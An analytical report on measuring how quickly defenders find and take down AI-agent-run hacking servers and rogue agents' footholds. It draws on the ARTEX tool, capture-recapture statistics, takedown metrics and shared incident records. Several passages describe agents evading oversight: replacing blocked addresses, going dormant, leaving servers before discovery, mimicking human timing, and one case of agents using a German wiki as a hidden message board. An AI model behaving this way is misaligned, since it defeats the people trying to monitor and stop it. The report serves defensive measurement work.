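ARTEX is a program that directs a team of AI agents through a hacking attempt, using whichever language model its operator connects. *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a developer known as Autumn-27 released it on GitHub in July for authorized security testing. Criminals and at least one state-aligned group adopted it. According to a November 13 FBI alert, summarized in *SecBlog Weekly 012* (Reed, 2026), some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The developer removed the code from GitHub on October 8.

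Like other criminals' tools, ARTEX is a borderline case, and many of its operators are security researchers or hired testers. But each operator runs ARTEX on a server with a console, a web page for controlling the agents. Many consoles are visible from the internet, so it is possible to count a large population of agent-run servers over several months.

The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers searched records of internet scans from June 1 to November 24 for the icon that every version of the console displays. They found 8,427 consoles, of which 7,596, or 90%, first appeared after the code was removed from GitHub. The article concludes that the removal was supposed to slow ARTEX down but that the opposite happened.

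The consoles that "first appeared" might be old ones the scanner had only just reached, new ones running copies of the code saved earlier, or new ones running code downloaded after October 8.

A change in scanning probably explains only a small part of the 8,427 new consoles. If the scanner had suddenly started to reach a large stock of old consoles, the weekly number of new ones would have jumped once and then fallen, but it stayed between 900 and 1,300. Lake (2026) reported in *ARTEX* that Censys, which runs its own internet-wide scans, found 1,465 hosts with exposed consoles in early November, so the population was large by then. However, the count is of internet addresses, so a console that moved to a new address would count twice. Some of the "new" consoles must be old ones that had moved.

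Outside observers can't tell whether an installation used saved or newly downloaded code. Someone who copied ARTEX in September could have installed it in November. The code was also still available in many places after October 8. An English translation appeared on GitHub that day and had more than 6,900 forks (copies made by other users) by November 24. For *The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere*, Cox (2026) spoke to several people who were distributing it. The headline of his accompanying newsletter, *I’m not going to remove the repository* (Cox, 2026), quotes a refusal to take it down.

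Removing the code did not switch off any consoles. By the definitions used here, the October 8 removal was therefore not a takedown of a foothold, and the 7,596 consoles are not reappearances. If we track the code itself, it reappeared within a day.

The evidence that the removal backfired is weaker than the headline suggests. Before October 8, 831 consoles had appeared. Fewer than ten a week were appearing in August, so most of the 831 must have appeared in September and the first week of October, at an average of about 140 a week. The weekly number was therefore already rising steeply before the removal. Afterward it reached roughly 1,100 and stayed in that range for nearly seven weeks, so its growth slowed at about the time the code came down. The removal may have helped, or most of the people who wanted ARTEX may have already found it. News coverage of attacks in South Korea, which began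 in early October, could have pushed the number up at the same time. A single series of counts, with nothing to compare it to, can't separate these effects.

### How long the consoles lasted

The median console stayed reachable for eight days, and 1,458 of the 8,427 (17%) stayed reachable for 30 days or more. Both figures probably understate how long the consoles lasted.

About 4,200 consoles, half of the total, were online in the last week of the data. Most of them were presumably still online when the data ended, so their full lifetimes are unknown. If the researchers calculated the median from the lifetimes observed up to then, the true median is longer than eight days.

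The 17% has a similar problem, because it includes consoles that appeared too late to reach 30 days by November 24. Only those that appeared by October 25 could have done so. At 900 to 1,300 new consoles a week, plus the 831 earlier ones, between about 3,000 and 4,000 had appeared by then. The 1,458 long-lived consoles are between 36% and 48% of those. So more than a third of the consoles that could have lasted a month did, about twice the share the published numbers seem to show.

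These are not takedown times, because an operator might have finished a job, moved to another address or put the console behind a password. The Hacker News also reports that the security firm ReversingLabs examined 184 copies of ARTEX that operators had set up and found agents replacing blocked internet addresses within minutes. When agents replace addresses that quickly, the lifetime of one address is a poor guide to how long an operation lasts.

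A takedown can look much larger when measured in hosts than in operators. About 650 of the 1,465 hosts Censys counted were in two blocks of identically configured machines, which leaves about 815 that look distinct. If the companies behind those two blocks acted on a report, the count could drop by 44% in a day, although perhaps only one or two operators had lost anything. Reed gives a slightly higher figure of more than 1,600 exposed consoles in early November, which the FBI attributed to Censys. The late November figure of 4,200 covers a whole week and comes from a different company's scans, so the difference shouldn't be read as growth.

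The consoles need little computing power because ARTEX has no language model of its own and sends requests to outside models. The FBI found that attackers preferred Chinese models, most often from DeepSeek's Flash family. Censys found software for running or reselling access to models on only 43 of the 1,465 hosts. For most of these agents, therefore, the cooperative share depends more on whether the model's supplier would act on a report than on who rents out the server. An operator who loses access to one model can connect another, so a supplier's ban would need the same follow-up as a server takedown.

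CyberStrikeAI, another hacking tool, could soon provide the comparison that ARTEX lacks. ThreatBook has discontinued the open-source version after attackers misused it, and The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that independent copies are still available. Censys found CyberStrikeAI on 70 of the hosts that ran ARTEX. Comparing weekly counts of CyberStrikeAI servers before and after its removal with counts for a similar tool that nobody removed would be a much fairer test of whether withdrawing the code slows its spread.

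## When would a change in the numbers mislead?

In break-ins that the security firm Mandiant investigated, the median time before anyone detected the intruders rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025 (*M-Trends 2026 Report*, 2026), so defenders seem to be losing ground. But the share of cases in which victims found the first evidence themselves also rose, from 43% to 52%, which looks like progress.

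Mandiant attributes the longer median largely to the number of cases involving espionage or North Korean IT workers, both of which had a median of 122 days. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, attributes the same increase to attackers' growing sophistication, particularly in evading defenses. Defenders are falling behind if the same kinds of attacker have become harder to find, but they may not be if Mandiant's clients just had more espionage cases. Separate medians for each kind of case in both years would help show which explanation is right.

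Takedown times and reappearance rates for rogue agents can also change when the balance between agents and defenders hasn't, or stay the same when it has shifted. Checking a second measure can usually reveal the problem.

### When better detection looks like failure

Suppose defenders discover 40 footholds a quarter, after an average of ten days. Then they start using a new scanner that finds the same 40 and another 20 that had been hidden for 100 days. The average time to discovery jumps to 40 days and the count rises by half, even though the agents have done nothing new and defenders have improved. Defenders can detect this by keeping the old search running and calculating its figures separately, which would still be 40 footholds and ten days.

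Earlier discovery can also make takedowns look slower. Suppose agents normally use a server for ten days before discovery and four more before takedown. A new tool flags such servers on day 3, but on weaker evidence, so the host needs six days to confirm the report and act. The time from discovery to takedown rises from four days to six, even though the agents' total time on the server falls from 14 days to 9.

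Defenders' own records leave out whatever they never found. Moore and Clayton (2010), in *How hard can it be to measure phishing?*, compared sites that a takedown company knew about with sites that only a competitor had detected. Sites imitating the company's client banks lasted a mean of 13 hours when the company knew about them and 112 hours when it did not. A company that measured only its own cases would therefore greatly overestimate how quickly sites come down. If it later began receiving its competitors' reports, its average could rise even as the sites came down sooner. The lifetimes to compare are those of sites that others found first.

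The length of time logs are kept can cause a subtler error. Mandiant points out that organizations typically keep logs for 90 days, while intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program that gives attackers continued access, lasted an average of 393 days. A defender with 90 days of logs who treats the oldest surviving trace as the start of the intrusion can never record a time to discovery above 90 days. If the defender starts keeping logs for two years, the figure may jump for that reason alone. When traces go back to the start of the logs, the recorded time is only a minimum, and defenders should report the share of such cases.

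### Agents that leave early or lie dormant

Suppose a server has the same chance of discovery every day, and discovery takes ten days on average. Agents then begin to abandon each server after five days. Defenders search as before, but they now catch only 39% of servers while agents are still using them, after an average of 2.3 days. The shorter average would make defenders look four times as fast, even though their discoveries have fallen by more than half.

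Hosting companies could look for evidence against that reading by checking a random sample of recently vacated machines for agents' files, where the law and their contracts allow it. If the number of footholds that ended without a takedown is rising, agents are leaving before defenders reach them.

An agent can also stay where it is and do nothing for two months. The count of active footholds then falls, and defenders who assume that an inactive foothold is no longer in use will record a takedown that never happened. One way to detect this is to compare old counts with later evidence about the same period. Suppose defenders first reported 50 footholds in use in March, but by December they had found evidence that 80 had been in use in March. If these revisions grow from one quarter to the next, the latest count is probably too low by a growing amount.

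### Changes in what gets counted

A figure can change suddenly just because its definition changed. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares two public databases, the AI Incident Database, with 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor, with 14,530 entries. The OECD's total includes 5,312 hazards, and its monitor also tends to pick up news stories that combine several events. Switching from the first database to the second would look like an increase of about tenfold. When an organization changes its counting rules, it should publish figures under both the old and new rules for at least one quarter.

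Incident counts also depend on how many sources publish reports. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogs publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, gets its largest block of records from a single research site. If that site closed, the count would drop even if agents' behavior hadn't changed. The registry also counts a whole campaign as one record, however many victims it had.

Companies can make their results look better by choosing what to count. According to Moore and Clayton, some takedown companies counted hundreds of phishing attacks when attackers had hijacked one machine, because the same page was reachable through every domain hosted on it. Counting distinct machines would have revealed the inflation.

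Comparisons between providers can also mislead. *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?* (Tajalizadehkhoob, Böhme and colleagues, 2017) studied phishing at 45,358 hosting providers and found that structural factors such as size and type of business explained 84% of the variation in abuse counts. A provider with more reports than last year may simply have more customers, so reports per customer are a better guide. Average takedown times can change when agents move between fast and slow providers, even if no provider changes its behavior.

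### Teams that get rewarded for speed

Rapid7's *2022 planning metrics that matter and curtailing the cobra effect* (2022) describes security analysts whose main motivation was to sort new alerts quickly. They accepted detection rules whose false alarms were easy to dismiss and rejected rules whose alerts took longer to investigate, even when those rules caught more real attacks. This led to a huge number of easily dismissed false alarms. The analysts were responding to the incentive, and Rapid7 does not accuse them of doing anything wrong.

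Dave Chismon of Britain's NCSC gives a similar warning about security operations centers (SOCs) in Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead*. Judging analysts by how fast they close cases pushes them to dismiss alerts instead of investigating, and judging them by how many detection rules they write produces a lot of poor rules. In Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC*, he says many common metrics are at best inaccurate and at worst harmful.

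The same thing could happen at an abuse desk. Suppose it receives 20 valid reports a week. Fifteen are easy and take one day each, while the other five take nine days because the customer disputes them or the evidence is complicated. The average is three days. If managers start rewarding speed, staff may put the hard cases aside. The average for completed takedowns would then drop to one day, while the number of footholds still in use would grow by five a week. Managers would see this immediately if they also tracked the number and age of open cases.

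Takedown times can fall misleadingly if staff mark hard cases as false alarms. This also takes the cases off the open list, so counting open cases won't reveal the problem. Someone outside the team has to recheck a random sample of dismissed reports. If the team has dismissed 1,000 reports and three in a sample of 50 are valid, it has probably left about 60 of the agents' footholds running.

### Estimating what nobody has found

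Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how many footholds nobody has found. Biologists used the method to count wild animals, and it goes back to work by Petersen in 1896 and Lincoln in 1930 (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026, *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections*).

Suppose a scan of the internet finds 60 footholds, and a separate search of payment records finds 50. Twenty are on both lists. The payment search therefore found a third of the footholds that the scan found. If it is just as good at finding those the scan missed, its 50 are a third of the total:

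N = 60 × 50 / 20 = 150

The two searches found 90 different footholds between them (60 + 50 − 20), so an estimated 60 are still unseen. The estimate is rough because there were only 20 matches. The 95% confidence interval for the total, a range built to contain the true value 95% of the time, runs from about 110 to 190, so the unseen number could be anywhere from about 20 to 100.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies more advanced versions of the method to deaths in Gaza, lists four assumptions behind the simple formula: the population doesn't change between searches, every member is equally easy to find, the searches are independent, and analysts recognize every match. All four would be less likely to hold for rogue agents. If the searches are a week apart, a server that lasts four days can't be on both lists. Missed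 matches also reduce the overlap, just as failed links hide reappearances. If analysts recognized only 15 of the 20 matches, the estimate would rise to 200.

The failure of independence is harder to notice and often makes the estimate too low, because different searches tend to find the same obvious cases. Suppose there are really 300 footholds, and most of them are well hidden:

| | Actual number | Found by the scan | Found by the payment search | Found by both |
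|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 60 | 36 | 30 | 18 |
| Hidden | 240 | 24 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 300 | 60 | 50 | 20 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula still gives 150, half the true number. Applying it to each row separately gives the correct numbers, 60 and 240. *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) recommends dividing the population like this because nobody can verify from two lists alone that the searches were independent. But the estimate of 240 is based on only two matches. With one match it would be 480, and with three it would be 160.

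Early estimates of the size of the web had this problem. In 1998 Lawrence and Giles estimated it from the overlap between six search engines, and recognized that their result was a lower bound because the engines tended to find the same pages. A 2004 reanalysis that allowed for some pages being easier to find than others gave an estimate about 2.5 times as high.

*Fishing for phishes* (2007) applied the method to phishing, comparing two lists of phishing sites over 80 days. It estimated that the lists captured about 80% of the blocks of internet addresses involved, but only about 40% of the scams. Defenders who counted address blocks would have thought they were seeing most of the problem.

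Searches that look in different places produce the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. *A different cup of TI?* examined two leading sellers of threat intelligence, meaning information about attackers and the addresses they use. Even for 22 attackers that both sellers claimed to track, their lists overlapped by an average of only 2.5% to 4.0%. If two such lists had 1,000 addresses each and 30 in common, the formula would give a total of more than 33,000. Some of those extra addresses may exist, but two companies that specialize in different regions would share few addresses even if together they had found nearly all of them. According to *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan*, the estimate is too low if being on one list makes being on the other more likely, and too high if being on one makes being on the other less likely.

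A change in how defenders cooperate could therefore create a false trend. Suppose the scanning and payment teams begin exchanging tips, and 30 footholds are on both lists the next quarter instead of 20. The estimated population falls from 150 to 100, though the number of agents hasn't changed. In *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) used a technique that could reveal such sharing. They marked program files with unique network addresses and watched for those addresses as the files passed between security companies. A third independent search would also help. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of disease records, strongly recommends at least three sources because testing for dependence between two requires a third.

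Defenders with only one search can compare it with its own repeats. Suppose 30% of the footholds in one weekly scan turn up again a week later, and 18% turn up after two weeks. As footholds disappear, the share falls to 0.6 times its previous value each week, so two scans on the same day would have had an overlap of 30% / 0.6 = 50%. The scan therefore finds about half of the footholds. Paris and colleagues used this approach to estimate that their web crawls captured about 46% of the pages they could have reached on German university sites. But the method overestimates coverage if the scan misses the same hidden footholds every week. No version of it can count footholds that none of the searches could find, such as an agent on a home computer that leaves no outside trace.

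### How many takedowns a trend requires

The figures vary by chance even when the method and the agents stay the same. The removal rate is the number of takedowns divided by the total time that known footholds spent running. If defenders carry out 25 takedowns in 250 foothold-days, the rate is 10% a day. When takedowns are independent and the true rate is constant, the 95% margin of error, as a fraction of the measured rate, is roughly 1.96/√n, where n is the number of takedowns. With 25 takedowns, the margin is about 40% of the measured rate either way, so the true rate could be from 6% to 14% a day. With 100 takedowns, it is about 20%.

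Comparing two periods takes more data because both rates are uncertain. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real change of a given size, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of takedowns needed in each period is then about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln k)²

where k is the new rate divided by the old one.

| Increase in the removal rate | Takedowns needed in each period |
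|---|---|
| 30% | about 230 |
| 50% | about 95 |
| Doubling | about 33 |
| Tripling | about 13 |

These numbers are optimistic if some footholds are much harder to remove than others. To detect a 30% change in the typical lifetime of phishing sites, defenders would need about 520 sites in each period if lifetimes varied as much as they did in the 2007 data. Means are even less reliable. Davidovič's *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report on computer outages, uses simulations to show that mean time to recovery is poorly suited to trend analysis.

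Takedowns that depend on a single decision also provide less evidence than the same number of independent takedowns. Treating the 339 actions in OpenAI's July response as independent would give an apparent margin of error of 11%, even though the company had handled only one incident.

### What to do while cases are few

The best-documented agent incidents of 2026 provide about three takedown times, none of them for a self-sustaining agent. Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June that their methods for detecting loss of control had not been validated against real incidents, because there were no confirmed ones. OpenAI's takedown time fell from 40 days to one, which may show that the company learned something, but two takedowns at one company are too few to establish a trend.

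A search that finds no rogue agents is also weaker evidence than it seems. If investigators search 300 randomly chosen servers and find none, as many as 1% of servers could still be running one, even if the search never misses an agent. If the share were 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no rogue agents about 5% of the time.

With so few cases, publishing the dates for each one makes more sense than publishing an average. Readers can then see why OpenAI's first message board lasted so long, which is more useful than knowing that the two cases averaged about 20 days.

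Defenders can also create test cases. In *PhishTime*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2020) set up 2,862 harmless imitations of PayPal's site over nine months, with PayPal's permission, and reported them to the blocklists that web browsers use. The average time to list a site was as low as 55 minutes for simple sites and up to 2 hours and 58 minutes for sites that used common tricks to avoid detection. Because the researchers ran the sites, they could also see which ones the blocklists never listed. They noticed a drop in blocking that seemed to come from a fault in PayPal's own detection system, which PayPal then fixed.

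Testers could imitate rogue agents' footholds by renting servers and running harmless agents on them, with the knowledge of a few senior people at the host. They could report some of these servers to time the takedowns, and leave others unreported to see whether anyone discovers them. Repeating an identical test every quarter would separate changes in defenders from changes in agents. If defenders find the planted footholds as fast as before but take longer to find real ones, the real agents have probably become better at hiding.

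Testers can choose how many footholds to plant, but a small test gives an imprecise result. If defenders find 15 of 20 planted footholds, their true success rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Testers can also plant only the kinds of footholds they have thought of, so a good score is weak evidence that defenders would find agents that use a new method of hiding.

Simulated exercises test people as well as their tools. Help Net Security reports that Chismon considers the time to detect and respond to attacks the only real proof that a security team works, but that real intrusions should be too rare to measure it well. Chismon therefore recommends red teaming, in which testers attack in secret, and purple teaming, in which attackers and defenders work together openly. Secret attacks are more realistic, but open ones are often better value because testers can try more routes in the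 same time. An exercise that sent an on-call employee an ambiguous alert about an agent would have been a good test of the weakness that kept OpenAI's first message board running.

Recording near misses can provide more cases to count. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) discusses keeping records of failures that someone catches before they take effect, and cites aviation's confidential reporting systems as a mature example. For rogue agents, a near miss might be an attempt to rent a server that fails an identity check. Near misses should be more common than established footholds, but their number can rise because agents try more often or because the checks have improved.

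### Reading the measures together

Comparing two related measures rules out explanations that either one alone would allow. *An Actual Complete List Of SOC Metrics (And Your Path To DIY)*, from the consultancy Forrester, goes a bit too far in calling a single metric useless unless you compare it with a related one.

| Change in the figures | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
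| Steady time to takedown, longer time to discovery | Agents are hiding better, or a new search has found old cases | Cases found by the old search alone |
| Faster takedown, shorter reappearance interval | Agents are preparing replacements in advance | Replacements per takedown |
| Faster takedown, more open cases | Staff are removing the easy cases first | Share still running 30 days after discovery |
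| Fewer discoveries, planted footholds found as often as before | There are fewer agents, or they hide in ways the tests don't cover | Traces on abandoned servers |
| Fewer discoveries, planted footholds found less often | Defenders are missing more | Broken tools, lost data or staff cuts |
| More discoveries, steady estimate of the total population | Defenders are finding a larger share | Whether the searches have begun to share tips |

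The first row matches the earlier worked example, in which slower discovery alone pushed the reproduction number above 1.

The change in the second row can look like a success when defenders are losing ground. Suppose an agent uses one server at a time, keeps it for ten days before discovery and four days after, and then needs ten days to set up another. It has a working server 58% of the time. Defenders then halve the time to takedown, from four days to two, but the agent learns to replace the server in one day. It now has a working server for 12 days out of every 13, or 92% of the time. If the reappearance interval had stayed at ten days, the faster takedown would have cut the figure to 55%.

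If agents move from small servers to large ones, they can gain computing power while all of these measures stay the same. This is another reason to record the size of each foothold.

Watching many measures also produces more false alarms. If an organization tracks eight unrelated measures and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given quarter, there is a 34% chance that at least one will seem to change when nothing has. Defenders can easily think of an explanation that fits whichever ones moved. They can guard against this by deciding before the figures arrive which pairs they will compare, how large a change would count, and what they would conclude from it.

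## How could many organizations record the same events in the same way?

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor that lists AI incidents from news coverage. It has at least three entries on the agents that used a German wiki as a message board in 2026. One dates the events to spring 2024, and another, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection*, gives May 2023 as the start. Both report more than 15,000 edits. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* gives no date, adds the Hugging Face break-in, and reports more than 18,000 messages.

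These three entries describe two events, both in 2026. A plot of the entries by year, with the undated one placed in 2026, would show one incident each in 2023, 2024 and 2026, with no apparent trend. Each entry's summary is labeled as AI-generated, but a program that downloads the dates would probably ignore the label.

Errors like these are common. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), AI agents collected 253 reports of incidents involving AI agents and compared each record with the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's own account. They confirmed 168 records unchanged and corrected 76, usually because of a wrong number, date or model name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. In one of those two, the headline was that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the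 broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Some of the corrected errors may have come from the agents that wrote the records rather than from the news.

A date that is off by a week may not affect an annual count, but it would make a two-day takedown time useless. Organizations that want to compare takedown times therefore need to record the dates used to calculate them, in a form that others can check.

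### A shared record

No single organization knows every date in a foothold's history. The host has the dates of the rental and the suspension, the researcher who found the agent has those of discovery and report, and a second company may be the first to see the agent return. A shared record would let each of them fill in the part they know. Here it is for an invented server and the one that replaced it, with all times in UTC:

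| Field | First server | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of foothold | Rented server with one GPU | Rented server with one GPU |
| Provider class | Small host, cooperative | Small host, untested |
| First use | May 3, 14:00 (host's billing records) | May 12, 21:00 (estimated from a wallet payment) |
| Discovery | May 9, 10:00, by an outside researcher | May 20, 08:00, by the same researcher |
| Report | May 9, 16:00 | May 20, 11:00 |
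| Action | May 11, 09:00, server suspended | None |
| Confirmed end | Last seen working 08:50, first seen offline 09:10 | None |
| Who acted | The host | Nobody |
| Evidence of an AI agent, and confidence | Agent program and task notes on the disk; high | Behavior seen from outside; medium |
| Links to earlier cases | None known | First server: same wallet and same login key |
| Still running? | No, checked May 31 | Yes, checked May 31, 08:00 |

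For the first server, the time to discovery was five days and 20 hours, and the time to takedown was 47 hours, six of which passed before the researcher sent the report. The reappearance interval was about 36 hours. The replacement was still up when the researcher last checked, 11 days after discovery, so its time to takedown is a censored observation.

The last row needs more than two possible answers. NetBeacon Institute's *NetBeacon Measurement and Analytics Platform (MAP)*, a system that tracks phishing and malware domains, has separate labels for domains that nobody has dealt with, domains whose status it could not determine, and domains it failed to process because of a technical fault. Without the last two labels, if the checking software broke for a week, it could look as if hosts had ignored every report that week.

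The record should also keep every change of status, not just the latest. *How is DNS Abuse Actually Measured?* (2025), from the German internet industry association eco, describes a phishing domain that stopped working and then came back, possibly because its owner had contested the removal. The phishing page itself was later removed. A record with only one end date would omit one of these removals.

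Organizations have to record evidence before a takedown, because the takedown may destroy it. As eco points out, once a web host has suspended a phishing site, the company responsible for the domain name may no longer see enough evidence to act. A host that wipes a server may also erase the only proof that an AI agent was running it, along with the keys that would link the server to a later one.

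Behavior alone should probably never justify more than medium confidence that an agent was in control. The three specialists whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed about behavior agreed that timing is a weak sign, because an agent can pause overnight to imitate a person. They put more trust in an agent's output, especially work far more thorough than the task needs. One gave the example of disguising a whole program's code where a human attacker would disguise a single function. But a person using AI tools could do the same. Bollinger and colleagues also mention a social network advertised as being only for AI agents, where people turned out to be operating or directing many of the accounts.

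### How two groups measured the same removals differently

The closest existing model for such a record comes from the domain name system, which turns names into network addresses. Several groups measure how quickly companies deal with malicious domains, and their results differ widely even though they use some of the same public blocklists.

| | DNS Research Federation | NetBeacon |
|---|---|---|
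| Clock starts | Appearance on a blocklist | Appearance on a blocklist |
| Whose action counts | Registrars and registries | Anyone's, including the web host's |
| Repeat reports of one domain | Counted again each day | Counted once a month |
| Time allowed | 1 day or 7 days | 30 days |
| Share dealt with | 20% in 1 day, 55% in 7 days | 80% to 90% |

The first column gives the rates at the end of the nine months to May 2025, from a report by the DNS Research Federation, a nonprofit. The rates had started at 13% and 20%. The report also explains most of the gap between the two groups.

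Suppose a malicious domain appears on a blocklist at noon every day from June 1 to June 5, and the registrar disables it at 6 p.m. on June 5. Under the federation's rules there are five reports, and the registrar acted within a day on only the last, a rate of 20%. Under NetBeacon's rules there is one domain, which someone dealt with within 30 days, a rate of 100%. Both figures are useful, since the first shows that the registrar ignored four warnings and the second that the domain eventually came down. For rogue agents, it makes sense to give each foothold one record that lists every report, so that anyone can calculate both figures.

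Counting rules affect trends as well as levels. Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* (2026) groups 2.2 million phishing reports from May to July into 1.45 million attacks on 1.13 million domain names. Compared with the previous three months, reports rose 43%, attacks 41% and domains 54%. According to eco, two groups with related methods measured the growth in maliciously registered domains between 2024 and 2025, and one found 8% while the other found 35%.

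Even one organization's results can change for reasons that are hard to identify. In DNS Research Federation's *Abuse Mitigation*, which used data up to November 2024, registrars made more than three-quarters of the removals. In the later report, registries made 64% of the removals that happened within a day. Registries may have become more active, but the federation had also changed which signs it counted as evidence that someone had acted. If every record included the version of the rules used to produce it, readers could tell when a rule change might explain a change in results.

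The timing of checks also affects how precisely a removal can be dated. The federation checks a domain on days 1, 3, 7 and 14 and at longer intervals after that, so a domain that is up on day 3 and down on day 7 could have been removed at any time in those four days. NetBeacon checks after five minutes, then at gradually longer intervals, and finally every 12 hours. Recording both the last check that found the domain up and the first that found it down, as in the invented record, shows how precise each removal time is.

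### Contracts, transparency reports and dwell time

ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system, has required registrars since April 2024 to act "promptly" when they have good evidence of phishing, malware or similar abuse, but its contracts don't set a number of hours. According to ICANN's *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations in the Registrar Accreditation Agreement*, registrars have to prove they complied if ICANN investigates, so they have a reason to keep dated records. But ICANN's monthly tables of complaints, notices and outcomes don't include takedown times. The rules also leave out country domains such as .nl, as SIDN's *ICANN’s anti-abuse measures look to be having the desired effect* notes, and they don't apply to servers or wallets.

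Those tables show why counting complaints is a poor substitute for recording times. According to ICANN (2026), phishing complaints rose from 1,189 in March to 3,988 in April, then fell to 658 in May. In May, ICANN rejected 2,853 complaints because the domain was already suspended and another 2,110 because there was no evidence that anyone had reported it to its registrar or registry. Most of these complaints must have arrived before May, since only 658 came in that month. The April peak therefore consisted mainly of complaints that ICANN could not use, and it is weak evidence of how much phishing there was.

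Requiring proof of an earlier report, as ICANN does, is a good rule for agents too. In two phishing cases during the year to May 2026, ICANN also accepted that a registrar had done enough by asking the domain's owner or reseller to act. That practice would be dangerous with a rogue agent, because the request could tip it off.

ICANN's next set of rules may help link related cases. According to Spamhaus, which tracks malicious domains, a registrar that identifies one malicious domain would have to check others with the same owner, account, infrastructure or behavior. A briefing for GAC, the committee that represents governments at ICANN, shows that the proposal was still in early discussion in June 2026. A host that followed the same rule after finding a rogue agent would look for other servers with the same payment source before suspending the agent's server.

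The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closer to requiring companies to report takedown times. Hosting services, including web hosts and cloud companies, must publish how many notices they receive about illegal content and the median time they take to act on them. Since July 2025, companies have had to collect these figures in a common template. However, the law exempts small companies from this reporting, and rogue agents may last longest on small hosts. It is also unclear whether a notice about a paying customer's AI agent would count as one about illegal content.

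If every host published how many footholds it removed within one day, how many within a week and how many were still running, anyone could add up the counts to get totals for the whole industry. Medians from different companies can't be combined this way. If one host has a median of one day and another has a median of 30 days, the median for both together is somewhere between the two, but the two medians aren't enough to calculate it.

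Mandiant measures how long intruders go undetected, which it calls dwell time and which is equivalent to time to discovery. Mandiant applies the same definition to every victim, but the figure covers only its own cases and doesn't include the time from discovery to takedown. The shared record includes who made each discovery, so its users could separate discoveries by victims from reports by outsiders, as Mandiant does.

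### Matching cases without revealing customers

To link the two servers in the example, somebody has to notice that the same wallet paid for both. The two hosts are competitors and may be in different countries. Neither wants to hand over its customer list, and privacy law may forbid it.

Exchanging hashes is a common first idea for comparing lists privately, but it offers little protection when there are few enough possibilities to try them all. A hash is a scrambled version of data that can't be directly unscrambled. Two companies that hash the same wallet address get the same result, so they can find matches without showing each other the addresses. However, the older and still widespread kind of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and a single graphics processor can hash every one in seconds. Used wallet addresses are public on the blockchain, so anyone can hash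 those too.

Private set intersection solves this by adding a secret on each side. In one version, both companies turn each wallet address into a number, h, using the same public method. Company A has a secret number a, and company B has a secret number b. They then do the following:

1. A raises each of its numbers to the power a and sends the results to B.
2. B raises those results to the power b and sends them back, along with its own numbers raised to the power b.
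3. A raises B's numbers to the power a and compares the two lists.

A wallet on both lists produces the same number whichever secret is applied first, because (hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ. The calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime number, which makes it impractical to work backward to h or to the secrets a and b. For example, with a tiny prime, 23, and h = 5, a = 3 and b = 7, A sends 10, B sends 17, and both end up with 14. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long or an equivalent method. A learns which of its wallets B also has, but not what else is on B's list.

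Someone could use this method to find out whether investigators had noticed a particular wallet, by putting it on their own list and seeing if it matched. The group would therefore have to choose its members carefully and limit how many items each could submit. The method also finds only exact matches, so it works for wallets, account names and keys but not for code that an agent has rewritten. For login keys, the companies would compare only the public half, so nobody would have to share a working secret.

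### Privacy and competition law

Publishing the records could also reveal who was involved, especially while there are few of them. If only one large cloud company closed a rogue agent's server on May 11, the date and the provider class would identify the company, and perhaps the customer too. Organizations could instead publish how long each step took and the quarter in which it happened, and keep the exact dates in a restricted file. Readers could still study each case individually. The first server's entry, for example, would show 140 hours to discovery, 47 hours to takedown and 36 hours to return, all in the second quarter.

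The list may also include innocent customers, such as the owner of a hijacked server or someone an analyst linked to an event by mistake. The restricted file therefore needs a way for people to correct it and a deadline for deleting details that are no longer needed.

Hosting companies may also worry that competition law forbids them from sharing information with rivals. The main danger is in sharing prices, spare capacity or customer lists, none of which the record needs. In 2014, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission advised companies that sharing information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if the sharing is properly designed. An agreement among competitors to refuse the same customers would be legally riskier, so it would be safer for each company to decide separately what to do about a match.

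### Self-reports and checks from outside

Providers have the fullest records, but they can decide what to leave out, and the worst ones will never send any. Outside checks time takedowns the same way for every provider, whether or not it cooperates.

Checking takedowns from outside is difficult. NetBeacon Institute's *Measuring & Attributing Disruption* (2026) gives the example of a website that returns a "forbidden" error to a checker. The host may have suspended the account, or the site may be blocking visitors from the checker's country. When several companies act at about the same time, the software may credit the takedown to whichever change it detects first. Registrars also object when a checker sends them too many requests.

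NetBeacon runs two measuring systems with different rules. One checks each domain and its web page for changes over 30 days, and continues after the first sign that someone has acted. The other checks only the domain, for up to seven days, and stops at the first such sign. The NetBeacon Institute estimates that including later removals and changes to web pages raises the measured rate by about 30%. It plans to start publishing median times, which would be the closest thing yet to an industry-wide measure of takedown times.

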